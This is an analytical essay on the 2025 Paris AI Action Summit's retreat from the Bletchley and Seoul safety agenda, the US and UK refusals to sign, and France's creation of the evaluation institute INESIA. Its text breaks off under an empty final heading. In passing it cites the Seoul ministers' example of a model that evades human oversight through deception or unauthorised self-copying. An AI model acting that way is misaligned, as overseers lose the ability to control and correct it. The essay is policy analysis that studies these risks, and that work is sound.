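# INESIA and the Paris AI Action Summit's turn away from safety

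## How the Paris summit moved away from safety, and who refused to sign

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international AI summits, after one the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and one it co-hosted with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. The first summit dealt mainly with AI safety, meaning efforts to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. In Paris the hosts gave most of the programme to investment, AI adoption and "public-interest AI", their term for data, tools and models funded as common goods. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing declaration.

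On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, the French government created a national institute to evaluate AI, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). Similar institutes elsewhere had grown out of the safety agenda that France was about to play down. INESIA may therefore have been an exception to the summit's turn away from safety, a part of it, or a formality that other governments expected of the host. Deciding which requires first knowing how big that turn was.

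### What governments had agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It focused on "frontier AI", general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse of these models and from problems in keeping them aligned with human intent. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They held that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including by testing them. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies with evaluation metrics and testing tools, but the declaration was not binding. It also covered public services,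 the digital divide and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so these subjects were already part of the summit series before France hosted.

Around the time of the Bletchley meeting, the British government launched what it described to the UK Parliament as the world's first AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own the same month. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the usual definition of an AI safety institute as a technical government body with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Its main work is safety evaluation, in which staff run a model through tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or misuse biology. The institutes also do research, help to write standards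 and connect governments with companies. Critics quoted by IAPS think such institutes are too narrow, too close to the industry they examine, or redundant where standards bodies already exist.

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those that had not yet published a framework for measuring the risks of their frontier models agreed to do so before the Paris summit. All sixteen also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *16 AI Companies Sign Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

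On the same day ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety, in a text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) published. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the statement did not define specific goals or mechanisms. The network nevertheless came into being. Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the mission statement in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). France was thus a founding member ten weeks before INESIA existed. (The members have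 since taken "safety" out of the name: it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.)

Of the work begun at Seoul, the work on risk thresholds was the most directly tied to the Paris summit. A threshold is the level at which developing or deploying a model would pose a severe risk unless someone added safeguards. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU's representative gave examples of severe risks, such as a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the French summit, but did not promise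 to adopt any. Some observers nonetheless treated Paris as a firm deadline for settling the thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, for example, included the warning that "the clock is ticking".

The Seoul summit had also begun to widen the agenda. Ministers there gave innovation and inclusivity equal priority with safety, and the UK government's published version of the leaders' declaration already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France therefore chose the name eight months before Trump took office, so it cannot have been a concession to his administration.

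### A bigger meeting with a different purpose

Laura Caroli, who covered the summit in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, thought the name was the clearest sign of the change, because "action" in practice meant adopting AI. The summit was also much larger than Bletchley, which Britain had capped at 100 people from 30 countries. France brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, and around 100 side events took place in the days before and after. The programme's five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trusted AI, and global governance. Safety had no theme of its own. The closest was trusted AI, and the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) likewise presented INESIA, the government's new institute, as one of the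 resources needed to create trust in AI.

The French president closed the first day with a speech to an audience full of investors. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) confirmed €109 billion of private investment in France, from French and foreign sources, for data centres, computing capacity and partnerships with large companies. He compared the sum, relative to the size of the country, with recent American announcements. He argued for France mostly on the basis of its electricity. More than 75 per cent of French power is nuclear, the country exports its surplus, and the government had identified 35 sites for data centres, so companies could "plug, baby, plug" instead of having to "drill, baby, drill". He also promised simpler rules at national and European level, and a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy" of fixed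 deadlines and streamlined procedures, named after the rebuilding of the cathedral.

Macron did attach conditions, saying France would continue to defend copyright, human creativity and the protection of children. He put off discussing "smart regulation" until the next day's session with heads of state, and he did not mention loss of control, dangerous capabilities or the testing of models. This is partly understandable, since few leaders would choose an investors' evening to talk about catastrophe. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, gave a similar message the next day, when she announced €50 billion of EU money on top of €150 billion pledged by companies and investors.

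The summit's main offer to non-investors was public-interest AI. France and eight partners (Chile, Finland, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) founded a platform and incubator for shared data, open models, computing power and technical assistance. A week earlier, the president of the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee had mentioned a foundation with €2.5 billion over five years, apparently the same scheme. France also led a coalition for sustainable AI with two UN bodies, UNEP and the International Telecommunication Union.

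The safety work requested at Seoul was ready for the Paris summit but remained at its margins. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, in which more than a hundred contributors assessed what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. It came out about a week before the summit, as the Seoul ministers had wanted, and Bengio discussed it at side events, some of which dealt with loss of human control. Many of the companies had also met their Seoul commitments by then, but they used the stage to show new products, and CSIS reports that none of them presented its safety framework in Paris.

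### France's case for a broader agenda

Anne Bouverot, the president's special envoy for the summit, defended the programme before deputies on 5 February. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she described a decision, taken after Bletchley, to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She argued that the more people understand and try AI, the more they see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than as science fiction. She also stated an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. In answer to American and Chinese advances, she wanted a French and European "third way" built on open-source models that are smaller, use less energy and serve specific purposes.

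Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser who stressed that he spoke only for himself, made the diplomatic part of the case. He counted more than 300 existing initiatives on AI governance and thought France could help break the deadlock. He also said that earlier debates had largely ignored relations between rich and poor countries, even though workers in the South label much of the data that the leading companies rely on. On this view, 30 countries with advanced AI industries could not legitimately set rules for the world, and their meeting left out the effects that most people would notice first, such as those on jobs and energy. The Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères summed up the national position in three adjectives: inclusive, sustainable and trusted.

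This is a reasonable argument for adding subjects, but it does less to explain why safety had to get less attention. At Seoul, the ministers addressed small firms, energy use and developing countries and still wrote six paragraphs on safety, including named dangers and a plan for thresholds. The preparations for Paris also included safety. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of the summit's working group on governance, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states had met for seven months with companies and civil society, and that their survey of the field covered safety frameworks.

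The summit's size may partly explain the shift. CSIS notes that consensus is much harder to reach among a hundred countries. China, which had signed at Bletchley, attended the Seoul summit but did not sign its more detailed ministerial statement. A general text can attract more signatories. The French government wanted many signatories as well as investors, and detailed language on severe risk would not have helped it attract either.

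### What the Paris declaration contains

The document has the title *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, and an English version is on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Diplomats did not write it in the room. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows the text going round to EU delegations on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The signatories affirm six priorities:

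- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- deploying AI in ways that benefit work and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- reinforcing international cooperation and coordinating governance.

Three actions follow. The founding members launch the public-interest platform. The participants welcome an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and they recognise a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. They also reaffirm an earlier UN commitment to set up a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

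The statement devotes one paragraph to safety, with three sentences and fewer than seventy words. The first says that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In the second, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Only the third sentence covers future work, saying that they will "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue work on transparency. Elsewhere, safety appears as one adjective in a series and as one item in a list of governance questions that ranges from sustainable development to intellectual property.

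Compared with the Bletchley text, the Paris declaration has obvious omissions. It does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm, loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signatories do not ask developers to do any testing, and they do not address the thresholds from Seoul, even to postpone them. They also leave out the safety institutes, the International Network and Bengio's report, which was at most two weeks old. The one danger they single out, AI's effect on the reliability of information, is real but was a secondary point at Bletchley. Neither declaration was binding, but there was a large change in what governments agreed to worry about together.

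The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), translates "Trust and Safety" as *la confiance et la sécurité* and "AI safety" as *sécurité de l'IA*. English speakers distinguish AI safety from AI security, a narrower concern with threats to a state or its systems, such as cyberattacks, weapons and foreign interference. French *sécurité* can cover both, so the word's use in INESIA's name does not show which one its founders meant.

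Reports differ on how many signed. The Canadian prime minister and the Élysée published identical lists of 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61 countries plus the two unions. The higher counts probably include late additions, since the Élysée told reporters on the day that more countries could still join. China and India are on every version of the list. Six countries that had backed the Bletchley declaration are missing from the official lists: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Press coverage focused on the last two.

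### Why the United Kingdom did not sign

Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that, when asked on the day why Britain had not signed, a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said only that it signs what is in its national interest. The spokesperson added that Britain was joining other initiatives and would keep working with France. A UK spokesperson gave the Financial Times a fuller explanation, saying that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security".

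The text supports Britain's complaints about governance and national security. On governance, the signatories mostly list existing forums and take note of them. The national security complaint is slightly more awkward, because a footnote in the French version limits the declaration to civilian uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous summits" (translated), and Britain had hosted or co-hosted both of those summits. But a civilian chatbot that can help build a weapon is still a national security problem, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts treated it as one, while the Paris text does not. Britain's stated objection was therefore that the declaration was too weak. The public explanations don't show whether the wish to stay close to Washington also played a part.

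### Why the United States did not sign

The American government gave no reason on the day. According to CSIS, US officials reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The declaration cites half a dozen UN and other international processes, ties the whole effort to the Sustainable Development Goals, and includes gender equality and linguistic diversity among its governance concerns.

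The vice president's speech is the best first-hand evidence of the American position. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the other leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and the partner of choice for other countries, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would favour workers, whom he expected AI to make more productive and never to replace. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its data protection law, and warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidised technology. He said the AI future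 "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance justified the dismissal by saying that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or protect the company from competitors. That is a fair question about any licensing scheme for AI models, but it hardly applies to the Paris declaration, which proposed no safety regulation and whose signatories wanted to avoid market concentration. None of Vance's four points concerned the declaration, so the reasons for the refusal to sign are known only from reports.

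He and Macron both wanted faster construction, lighter rules and abundant electricity. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* reported that Macron answered the speech by defending "rules" and a "framework of trust" for AI. But the day before, Macron had promised investors that he would simplify the rules. The dispute in Paris was chiefly about European digital law and whether the United Nations should deal with AI, and it barely touched on severe risks from advanced models.

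The French text had almost no safety content, but the United States, the government most impatient with talk of safety, still refused to sign it. The United Kingdom, which had started the summit series, found the text too thin and also refused. These two countries had the oldest safety institutes. The International Network's other eight founding members signed, if the EU's signature counts for the Commission.

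## How and why France created INESIA ten days before the summit

Unlike the United States and the United Kingdom, France had no AI safety institute when it helped found the International Network. The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, had been calling for one since April 2023. The government adopted the idea in stages and changed it considerably.

### The proposals that came before

Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) sets out the most detailed plan. In it, Milo Rignell warned that France was falling behind Britain, the United States and Singapore, which had all announced institutes in late 2023. France was about to host a summit, but none of its public bodies had the staff or money to test large general-purpose models.

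Rignell wanted the government to open an evaluation centre in the first half of 2024. It would test the most advanced models, coordinate French work on technical standards, and help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. He suggested that LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, host the centre because it already had about 15 specialists in AI evaluation. The centre would need at least 10 full-time staff to support companies and another 40 to 50 to test models for safety and cybersecurity.

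Rignell proposed that Parliament later turn this centre into an independent authority with the power to supervise general-purpose AI. He insisted on independence because governments want to lead in AI themselves. If stronger systems became hard to build without growing risks, a government might play the risks down and cut spending on evaluation. He therefore preferred an independent authority to an agency attached to the government, such as ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. His model was nuclear safety, where France had an independent regulator with a budget of €68 million and a separate expert institute with €288 million.

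Rignell consulted several people who later worked on the summit or INESIA, though they were not bound by his conclusions. They included Anne Bouverot, who became the summit's special envoy; Fabien Le Voyer of the computer science institute Inria; and an AI project director at the DGE, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate.

The government's expert Artificial Intelligence Commission reported in March 2024 and was much less worried about extreme risks. Its English summary, *Our AI* (2024), says that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". The commissioners were concerned about bias, leaks of confidential information, cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of the technology in a few hands. They thought France could become a pioneer in evaluating AI if it organised its "evaluation and market surveillance network". Market surveillance means checking that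 products on sale obey the law, so the proposal covered more than tests of frontier models. They also proposed an international fund for public-interest AI with €500 million a year, the same annual amount as the foundation discussed just before the summit. The report therefore contained both the case for French evaluation capacity and the summit's main offer almost a year before Paris.

On 23 May 2024, two days after the Seoul leaders' meeting, LNE and Inria signed a partnership to set up an AI evaluation centre. LNE's *AI* (2024) explains that the centre's methods were meant to help put the AI Act into practice and support France's international initiatives. Before the summit, CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, wrote that LNE was going to set up the national evaluation body, which would be the closest French equivalent of an AI safety institute.

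### The launch on 31 January 2025

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, launched INESIA on 31 January. According to Indiplomacy (2025), which credits its text to the French foreign ministry, she said the institute would help people understand AI models "to build trust" and enable everyone "to use AI in confidence".

*The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (Campus France, 2025) quotes a longer explanation from the economy ministry. The ministry connected the institute with the priorities of the Seoul Declaration and with "guaranteeing national security". It also wanted to support the development of AI and the resulting transformation of the economy. It argued that France needed tools to make AI secure so that the technology could develop and sensitive sectors such as medicine, education and industry could use it within a proper framework.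 In its view, France had to anticipate risks while supporting innovation. The announcement combined the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul with an argument for adoption that would have fitted easily into the Paris programme.

Seoul had produced only an ambition to build a network, and France was already taking part in the network's work without INESIA. Indiplomacy mentions that France supplied cybersecurity datasets for a joint testing exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. Some later accounts therefore overstate the link between INESIA and Seoul. *The AI Race* (De Giovanni, 2025), for example, says that France fulfilled its Seoul commitments by opening the institute and co-chairing the Paris summit.

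The accounts of the launch do not explain why it happened that week. Rignell had argued a year earlier that a host country without its own evaluation body would lack an indispensable tool, which is a plausible reason. But if the government had followed his timetable, the centre would have opened months earlier.

### Who runs INESIA and who works in it

Two bodies steer INESIA. The SGDSN is the Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security, and the DGE deals with business and industry. Neither had a leading role in Rignell's plan or in the partnership between LNE and Inria.

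The staff come from four member bodies:

- ANSSI contributes cybersecurity expertise, including experience in testing and certifying digital products. It is part of the SGDSN.
- Inria contributes research. It coordinates the research side of France's AI strategy and leads INESIA's research programme, which is meant to involve scientists from other institutions.
- LNE contributes practice in measurement. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics.
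- PEReN, a team of digital regulation experts at the economy ministry, contributes knowledge of how to examine companies' algorithms from outside. It already worked with Inria on a project that studies how platforms such as Amazon and Booking.com set prices and rank offers.

INESIA has no legal personality. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Le Voyer said the government had created no new entity, but the arrangement would let the members work together with a common strategy. INESIA also has no regulatory power, and its role is to support the authorities that apply the rules.

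Because INESIA has no legal personality, it cannot hold its own funds or sign contracts, and has to spend money through its members or the ministries above them. LNE mentions support from France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan, but gives no amount. INESIA also cannot employ anyone, so it has no jobs of its own to offer researchers who are considering an AI company. Its specialists stay on the payroll of the bodies that lend them, under those bodies' pay rules, and work for INESIA alongside their other duties.

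The institute's independence is also limited. ANSSI, Rignell's example of what to avoid, is now a member, and its parent body is one of the two bodies that steer the institute. The other belongs to the ministry that wants AI to transform the economy, which is close to the conflict of interest Rignell described. No statute protects INESIA if its evaluators reach a conclusion the government dislikes, though its members have scientific reputations to protect, and Karteek Alahari called his own institute, Inria, "a neutral actor".

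INESIA also needs agreements with developers to test models thoroughly before release, and one of its members or the state would have to sign them. Rignell had expected a French centre to benefit from an arrangement made around the Bletchley summit, under which a few governments, including France's, could test leading companies' models before release. The launch announcements do not mention any such access. The AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for evaluating general-purpose models, so INESIA cannot require developers to give it access.

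There is a good argument for starting with existing teams. Rignell would have done so, because a new authority needs a vote in parliament, and he did not want another public body. France also had the relevant skills, though they were scattered. INESIA looks much like the first stage of his plan, with the security services added and no commitment to the independent authority that was supposed to follow.

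### Its means compared with those of other institutes

The launch announcements gave no budget or staff number for INESIA. The available French figures are for its members. LNE had about fifteen AI evaluators in January 2024. ANSSI had 696 staff according to SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024*, but most of the agency's work is unrelated to testing AI models, so this number is a poor measure of the institute's strength.

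Britain and Canada each gave their institutes dedicated funding. Rignell, citing the British government's overview of its institute, put the UK funding at £100 million a year in January 2024. Canada's federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year. The Canadian institute is a fairer comparison for France, because the British one was exceptional from the start. The Canadian government published a sum before its institute opened, so outsiders could later ask what the money had bought, whereas INESIA's founders published no such figure.

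### Three missions

The government gave INESIA three missions: to analyse systemic risks to national security, to support the application of AI regulation, and to test the performance and reliability of models.

The national security mission is the closest to the Bletchley agenda. LNE describes it as "securing advanced models", and advanced models were the subject of the Bletchley Declaration. But the French announcements cover the misuse risks raised at Bletchley better than the alignment risks. They mention cybersecurity several times, but not biological weapons, deceptive models or loss of human control. A team that analyses systemic risks could still study all of these under the mission.

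INESIA's task of supporting regulation comes from EU law, not from either summit. Le Voyer considered this task the "major difference" between INESIA and the other institutes in the network. INESIA would provide metrics, methods and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover requirements such as reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. It would cover all the systems that the Act regulates, including those that are neither generative nor advanced. This makes the mission much broader than the frontier-model testing discussed at Bletchley, and it suits the Paris theme of trusted AI, since most of these systems are ordinary products. Rignell had also made an economic argument, that public help with compliance would give French companies an advantage over large foreign competitors. But regulators can use INESIA's methods to enforce binding requirements, which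 neither summit produced.

Tests of performance and reliability use the same method as the safety institutes' tests, but mostly serve the aims of the Paris summit. The clearest example is a public ranking of language models that Inria was preparing with LNE, the national AI coordination team, the company Hugging Face and GENCI, which provides computing power for French research. One of its tests used questions from the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam, to compare models' performance in French. The ranking could help a ministry or company choose a model, and it supports the linguistic diversity that the Paris declaration favoured, but it does not show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Testing reliability is closer to safety work, because a model that makes confident errors in a hospital can hurt people even if it is far from the most advanced.

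### What the word "sécurité" means in the name

French has a second word, *sûreté*, which often means protection against accidents and failures. The nuclear safety regulator that Rignell admired was the *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, and he translated "AI Safety Institute" as *Institut de Sûreté de l'IA*. INESIA's founders therefore had an established alternative when they chose *sécurité*.

LNE, Inria and the foreign ministry text in Indiplomacy all use "security" in the institute's English name, but Campus France calls INESIA an institute for "the evaluation and safety of AI" in one place and writes of "assessing and securing" AI in another. LNE's English text gives the aims of the International Network as "safety, inclusivity and trust", while Campus France's gives them as "security, inclusiveness and trust". Both seem to translate the same French phrase.

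None of these documents explains why the name uses "sécurité". The SGDSN's steering role and the ministry's reference to national security fit the narrower meaning, AI security. But the French text of the Paris declaration also uses "sécurité" for "safety", so the name may follow the government's usual translation. "Evaluation" is easier to trace, because both Rignell and the partners at LNE and Inria had planned an evaluation centre.

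### INESIA in the summit's official documents

INESIA does not appear in the Paris declaration, and Macron's speech to investors did not mention model testing. The government did connect the institute with the summit's themes elsewhere. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle counted INESIA among the means of creating trust, listed it next to plans for public discussion of AI in cafés, and called it "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe). Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier, so the claim could be true only of the European Union. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* says more carefully that France was the first EU member state to join the International Network.

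Inria went furthest in tying INESIA to the summit. Le Voyer placed the institute under the summit's trust theme and presented the ranking of language models and a report on AI's cybersecurity risks as contributions made through INESIA. But even he described it as France's part in the network of safety institutes, not as a product of the summit. The economy ministry had also cited Seoul as the basis for its decision.

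The cybersecurity report also shows that INESIA still barely existed as a public body. ANSSI presented *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach* on 7 February, a week after INESIA's launch, with 19 international partners and five French ones. Inria, LNE and PEReN each signed it under their own names, and INESIA was not listed as a partner.

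## How commentators read the summit and the new institute

Commentators judged the summit quickly and at length. Fewer wrote about INESIA, and most of those gave it only a sentence or two. The two reactions are connected because people who thought the summit had abandoned safety had reason to look for exceptions.

### The case against the summit

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the advisory firm DGA Group, attributes the same phrase to Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was vague and unambitious.

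Other critics said the organisers had left little room for safety. DGA Group says the organisers took panels on AI safety off the official programme at the last minute and moved a panel on Bengio's report to a side event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Researchers and companies presented new security threats and safety frameworks at hastily arranged sessions in hotels around Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of present-day harms "notably muted". These harms should have had more time if the organisers had only wanted to move from speculative dangers to current ones.

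Companies may have been silent in Paris about their safety frameworks because the hosts gave them no official session on the subject. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, say the programme excluded any follow-up to the promises companies had made in Seoul. Some firms may also have been glad to avoid the subject.

The AI analyst Peter Wildeford made the most developed argument. He argued that summits exist to help governments set common limits together, because competing companies cannot agree on them by themselves and single governments face a similar problem. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he wanted governments to press companies for clear danger thresholds, the ability to detect when a model reaches them, and plans for what to do next. He thought Paris did not take "even a single step in this direction". As an example of the consequences,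 he cited Mistral, the leading French AI company, which had promised a safety framework at Seoul and had not produced one by the summit. Hardly anyone seemed to mind, although voluntary promises only work if someone objects when they are broken.

France may not have been solely responsible for the gaps in the declaration. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted the text not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre, lists the same three objections. But the organisers left out only existential risk and kept the other two subjects in the final text, so they were evidently willing to refuse American demands. Either they gave way on the point that mattered least to them, or they had never planned to include it.

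### The case for a broader agenda

Some of the argument for a different kind of summit came from outside the French government, well before the event. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Pouget (2024) saw an opening for France to change how governments talked about AI after Bletchley, but wrote that Paris "first must hone its alternative vision".

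Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told deputies on 18 March that the summit had been an immense success, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). She argued that AI would change so much that its development could not be left to a few large companies, and that countries with no AI industry had to share in the benefits. France had therefore invited the whole world, not just the countries that build the best-known models. She called Paris a first step and still hoped to win Britain over.

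She also said the declaration aimed to control the use of algorithms in sensitive fields, but that aim is hard to find in the text. Her other examples were stronger. Current AI, the foundation for public-interest AI, started with €400 million, and the sustainability coalition had UN support. Bletchley did not produce results of this kind.

In response to the argument about breadth, Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that the UN, the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI were already working on the wider social effects of AI and on sharing its benefits. Bletchley had added a meeting on the most advanced models, which those bodies did not provide. On this view, France turned the one specialised forum into another general one. The case for inviting more countries also doesn't explain why the organisers took safety panels off the programme.

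Some critics saw merit in the wider agenda. Torchio called Macron's ambitions "commendable" and thought Europe could benefit from combining safety with growth. Wildeford welcomed the investment in French AI, partly because he wanted the United States to have a serious democratic competitor. Campos and Touzet suggested that future summits have two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for public-interest uses. Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred to separate the two subjects, arguing that mixing them would produce weak texts on both. Both proposals imply that the subjects in the Paris programme deserve international attention.

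The organisers had also assumed that fear of AI would fade as people got to know it. Campos and Touzet saw banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Later polling gives this assumption little support. In spring 2026, CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reported that 75 per cent of French respondents feared losing control of some AI systems and 78 per cent worried that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons. CeSIA campaigns on these risks and commissioned the poll, and Anthropic had just announced a model with alarming hacking abilities, so the figures may overstate public concern. They still suggest that worry about extreme risks extends beyond a small circle of specialists.

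Wildeford had expected the mood among governments to change again by 2026. It did to some extent in France, which held the G7 presidency that year and, as CeSIA noted, made an international consensus on AI safety one of its digital priorities.

### Who noticed INESIA

Several detailed accounts of the summit do not mention INESIA. CSIS asked whether the concept of AI safety had disappeared, and its answer covered the British and American institutes and a new Chinese body, but not INESIA, which France had opened eleven days before the summit ended. DGA Group discussed the same three countries. Campos and Touzet found hopeful signs in the UK institute and in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Ó hÉigeartaigh named institutes in Britain, the United States and China as places where technical work could continue.

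These authors may not have known about INESIA, which had published nothing, and their silence is not a judgement on its quality. The French government had done little to publicise it. On 5 February, five days after the launch, a deputy asked the summit's envoy, Anne Bouverot, how France would protect critical infrastructure and guard against foreign interference through AI. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Bouverot talked about talent, data centres, start-ups and computing power in her answer. Nobody at the hearing mentioned the institute, although its first mission was to analyse risks to national security.

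Wildeford gave the fullest outside assessment. He called INESIA "a welcome step to complement the EU AI Office" in evaluating AI, but thought it was mainly a joint programme of existing organisations "without new resourcing". He said the same of India's new institute, and described China's as a consortium of eight institutions. He worried that a government could group organisations together without gaining any capacity to understand the technology, and that the partners might hinder each other.

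Christelle D'Intorni, a French deputy from the right-wing UDR group, raised a similar doubt at Chappaz's hearing in March. She asked what resources INESIA would have and whether it might be "a small observatory" (translated), powerless against the information warfare of larger states. Chappaz answered that the government had taken a pragmatic approach and combined the strengths of existing institutes because an additional structure would have cost more. She did not give a budget or a number of staff.

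France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, CIANum, gave a more favourable assessment in April 2026. Anthropic had given its Mythos model to a handful of organisations, almost all of them American, and the council asked what capacity France and Europe had to evaluate such models themselves. Its paper *AI and Cybersecurity* called for "accelerated structuring" of a European evaluation ecosystem around INESIA and leading AI laboratories. The council evidently saw INESIA as the natural centre for this work, but thought that most of the ecosystem still had to be built more than a year after INESIA's launch.

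Four explanations of INESIA emerge from this material. Commentators stated two, and the other two are inferences from official documents and other governments' actions at the time.

### A promise made at Seoul

De Giovanni, the lawyer who wrote that France had "fulfilled its commitments" from Seoul, advocates this explanation most clearly. Torchio similarly writes that ten countries and the EU pledged at Seoul to establish safety institutes, and that France then launched one.

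De Giovanni names France among the countries that adopted the Seoul Declaration and agreed to create the network of institutes. This is hard to reconcile with a correction in *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a guide for people interested in AI safety. The correction says that France "did not take part" in the Seoul announcement on cooperation between institutes, and instead announced an evaluation centre at VivaTech, a technology fair held in Paris at the same time.

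The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the Seoul text did not oblige anyone to found an institute. The economy ministry cited Seoul's priorities at the launch, but this shows only that officials wanted people to see a connection. The VivaTech announcement suggests that a French plan, drawn up by LNE and Inria, was already under way.

### Technical work behind the speeches

INESIA may have let French specialists continue the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits while their leaders talked about growth. None of the commentators says this, but there is some evidence for it. Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari told Inria in an interview that the Paris summit continued an international discussion on evaluation and risks, and that Inria had been working on these subjects with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for more than a year. Chappaz also told deputies that INESIA was part of the international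 effort of the AI safety institutes, which share good practice on the security of models.

The cybersecurity paper from the week before the summit fits this pattern. ANSSI and its partners presented it at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris's scientific days, away from the investors at the Grand Palais. But the paper is mainly about attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a hospital's model. The Bletchley summit focused more on what a powerful model could help an attacker do, or might do itself, and the paper does little to continue that part of the agenda.

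INESIA's founders saw evaluation and growth as compatible. LNE wrote that the institute would foster public trust, which it called "fundamental to the widespread adoption of artificial intelligence". The specialists could therefore continue their work without contradicting Macron, as long as their results did not give people reasons to slow down.

### From safety to national security

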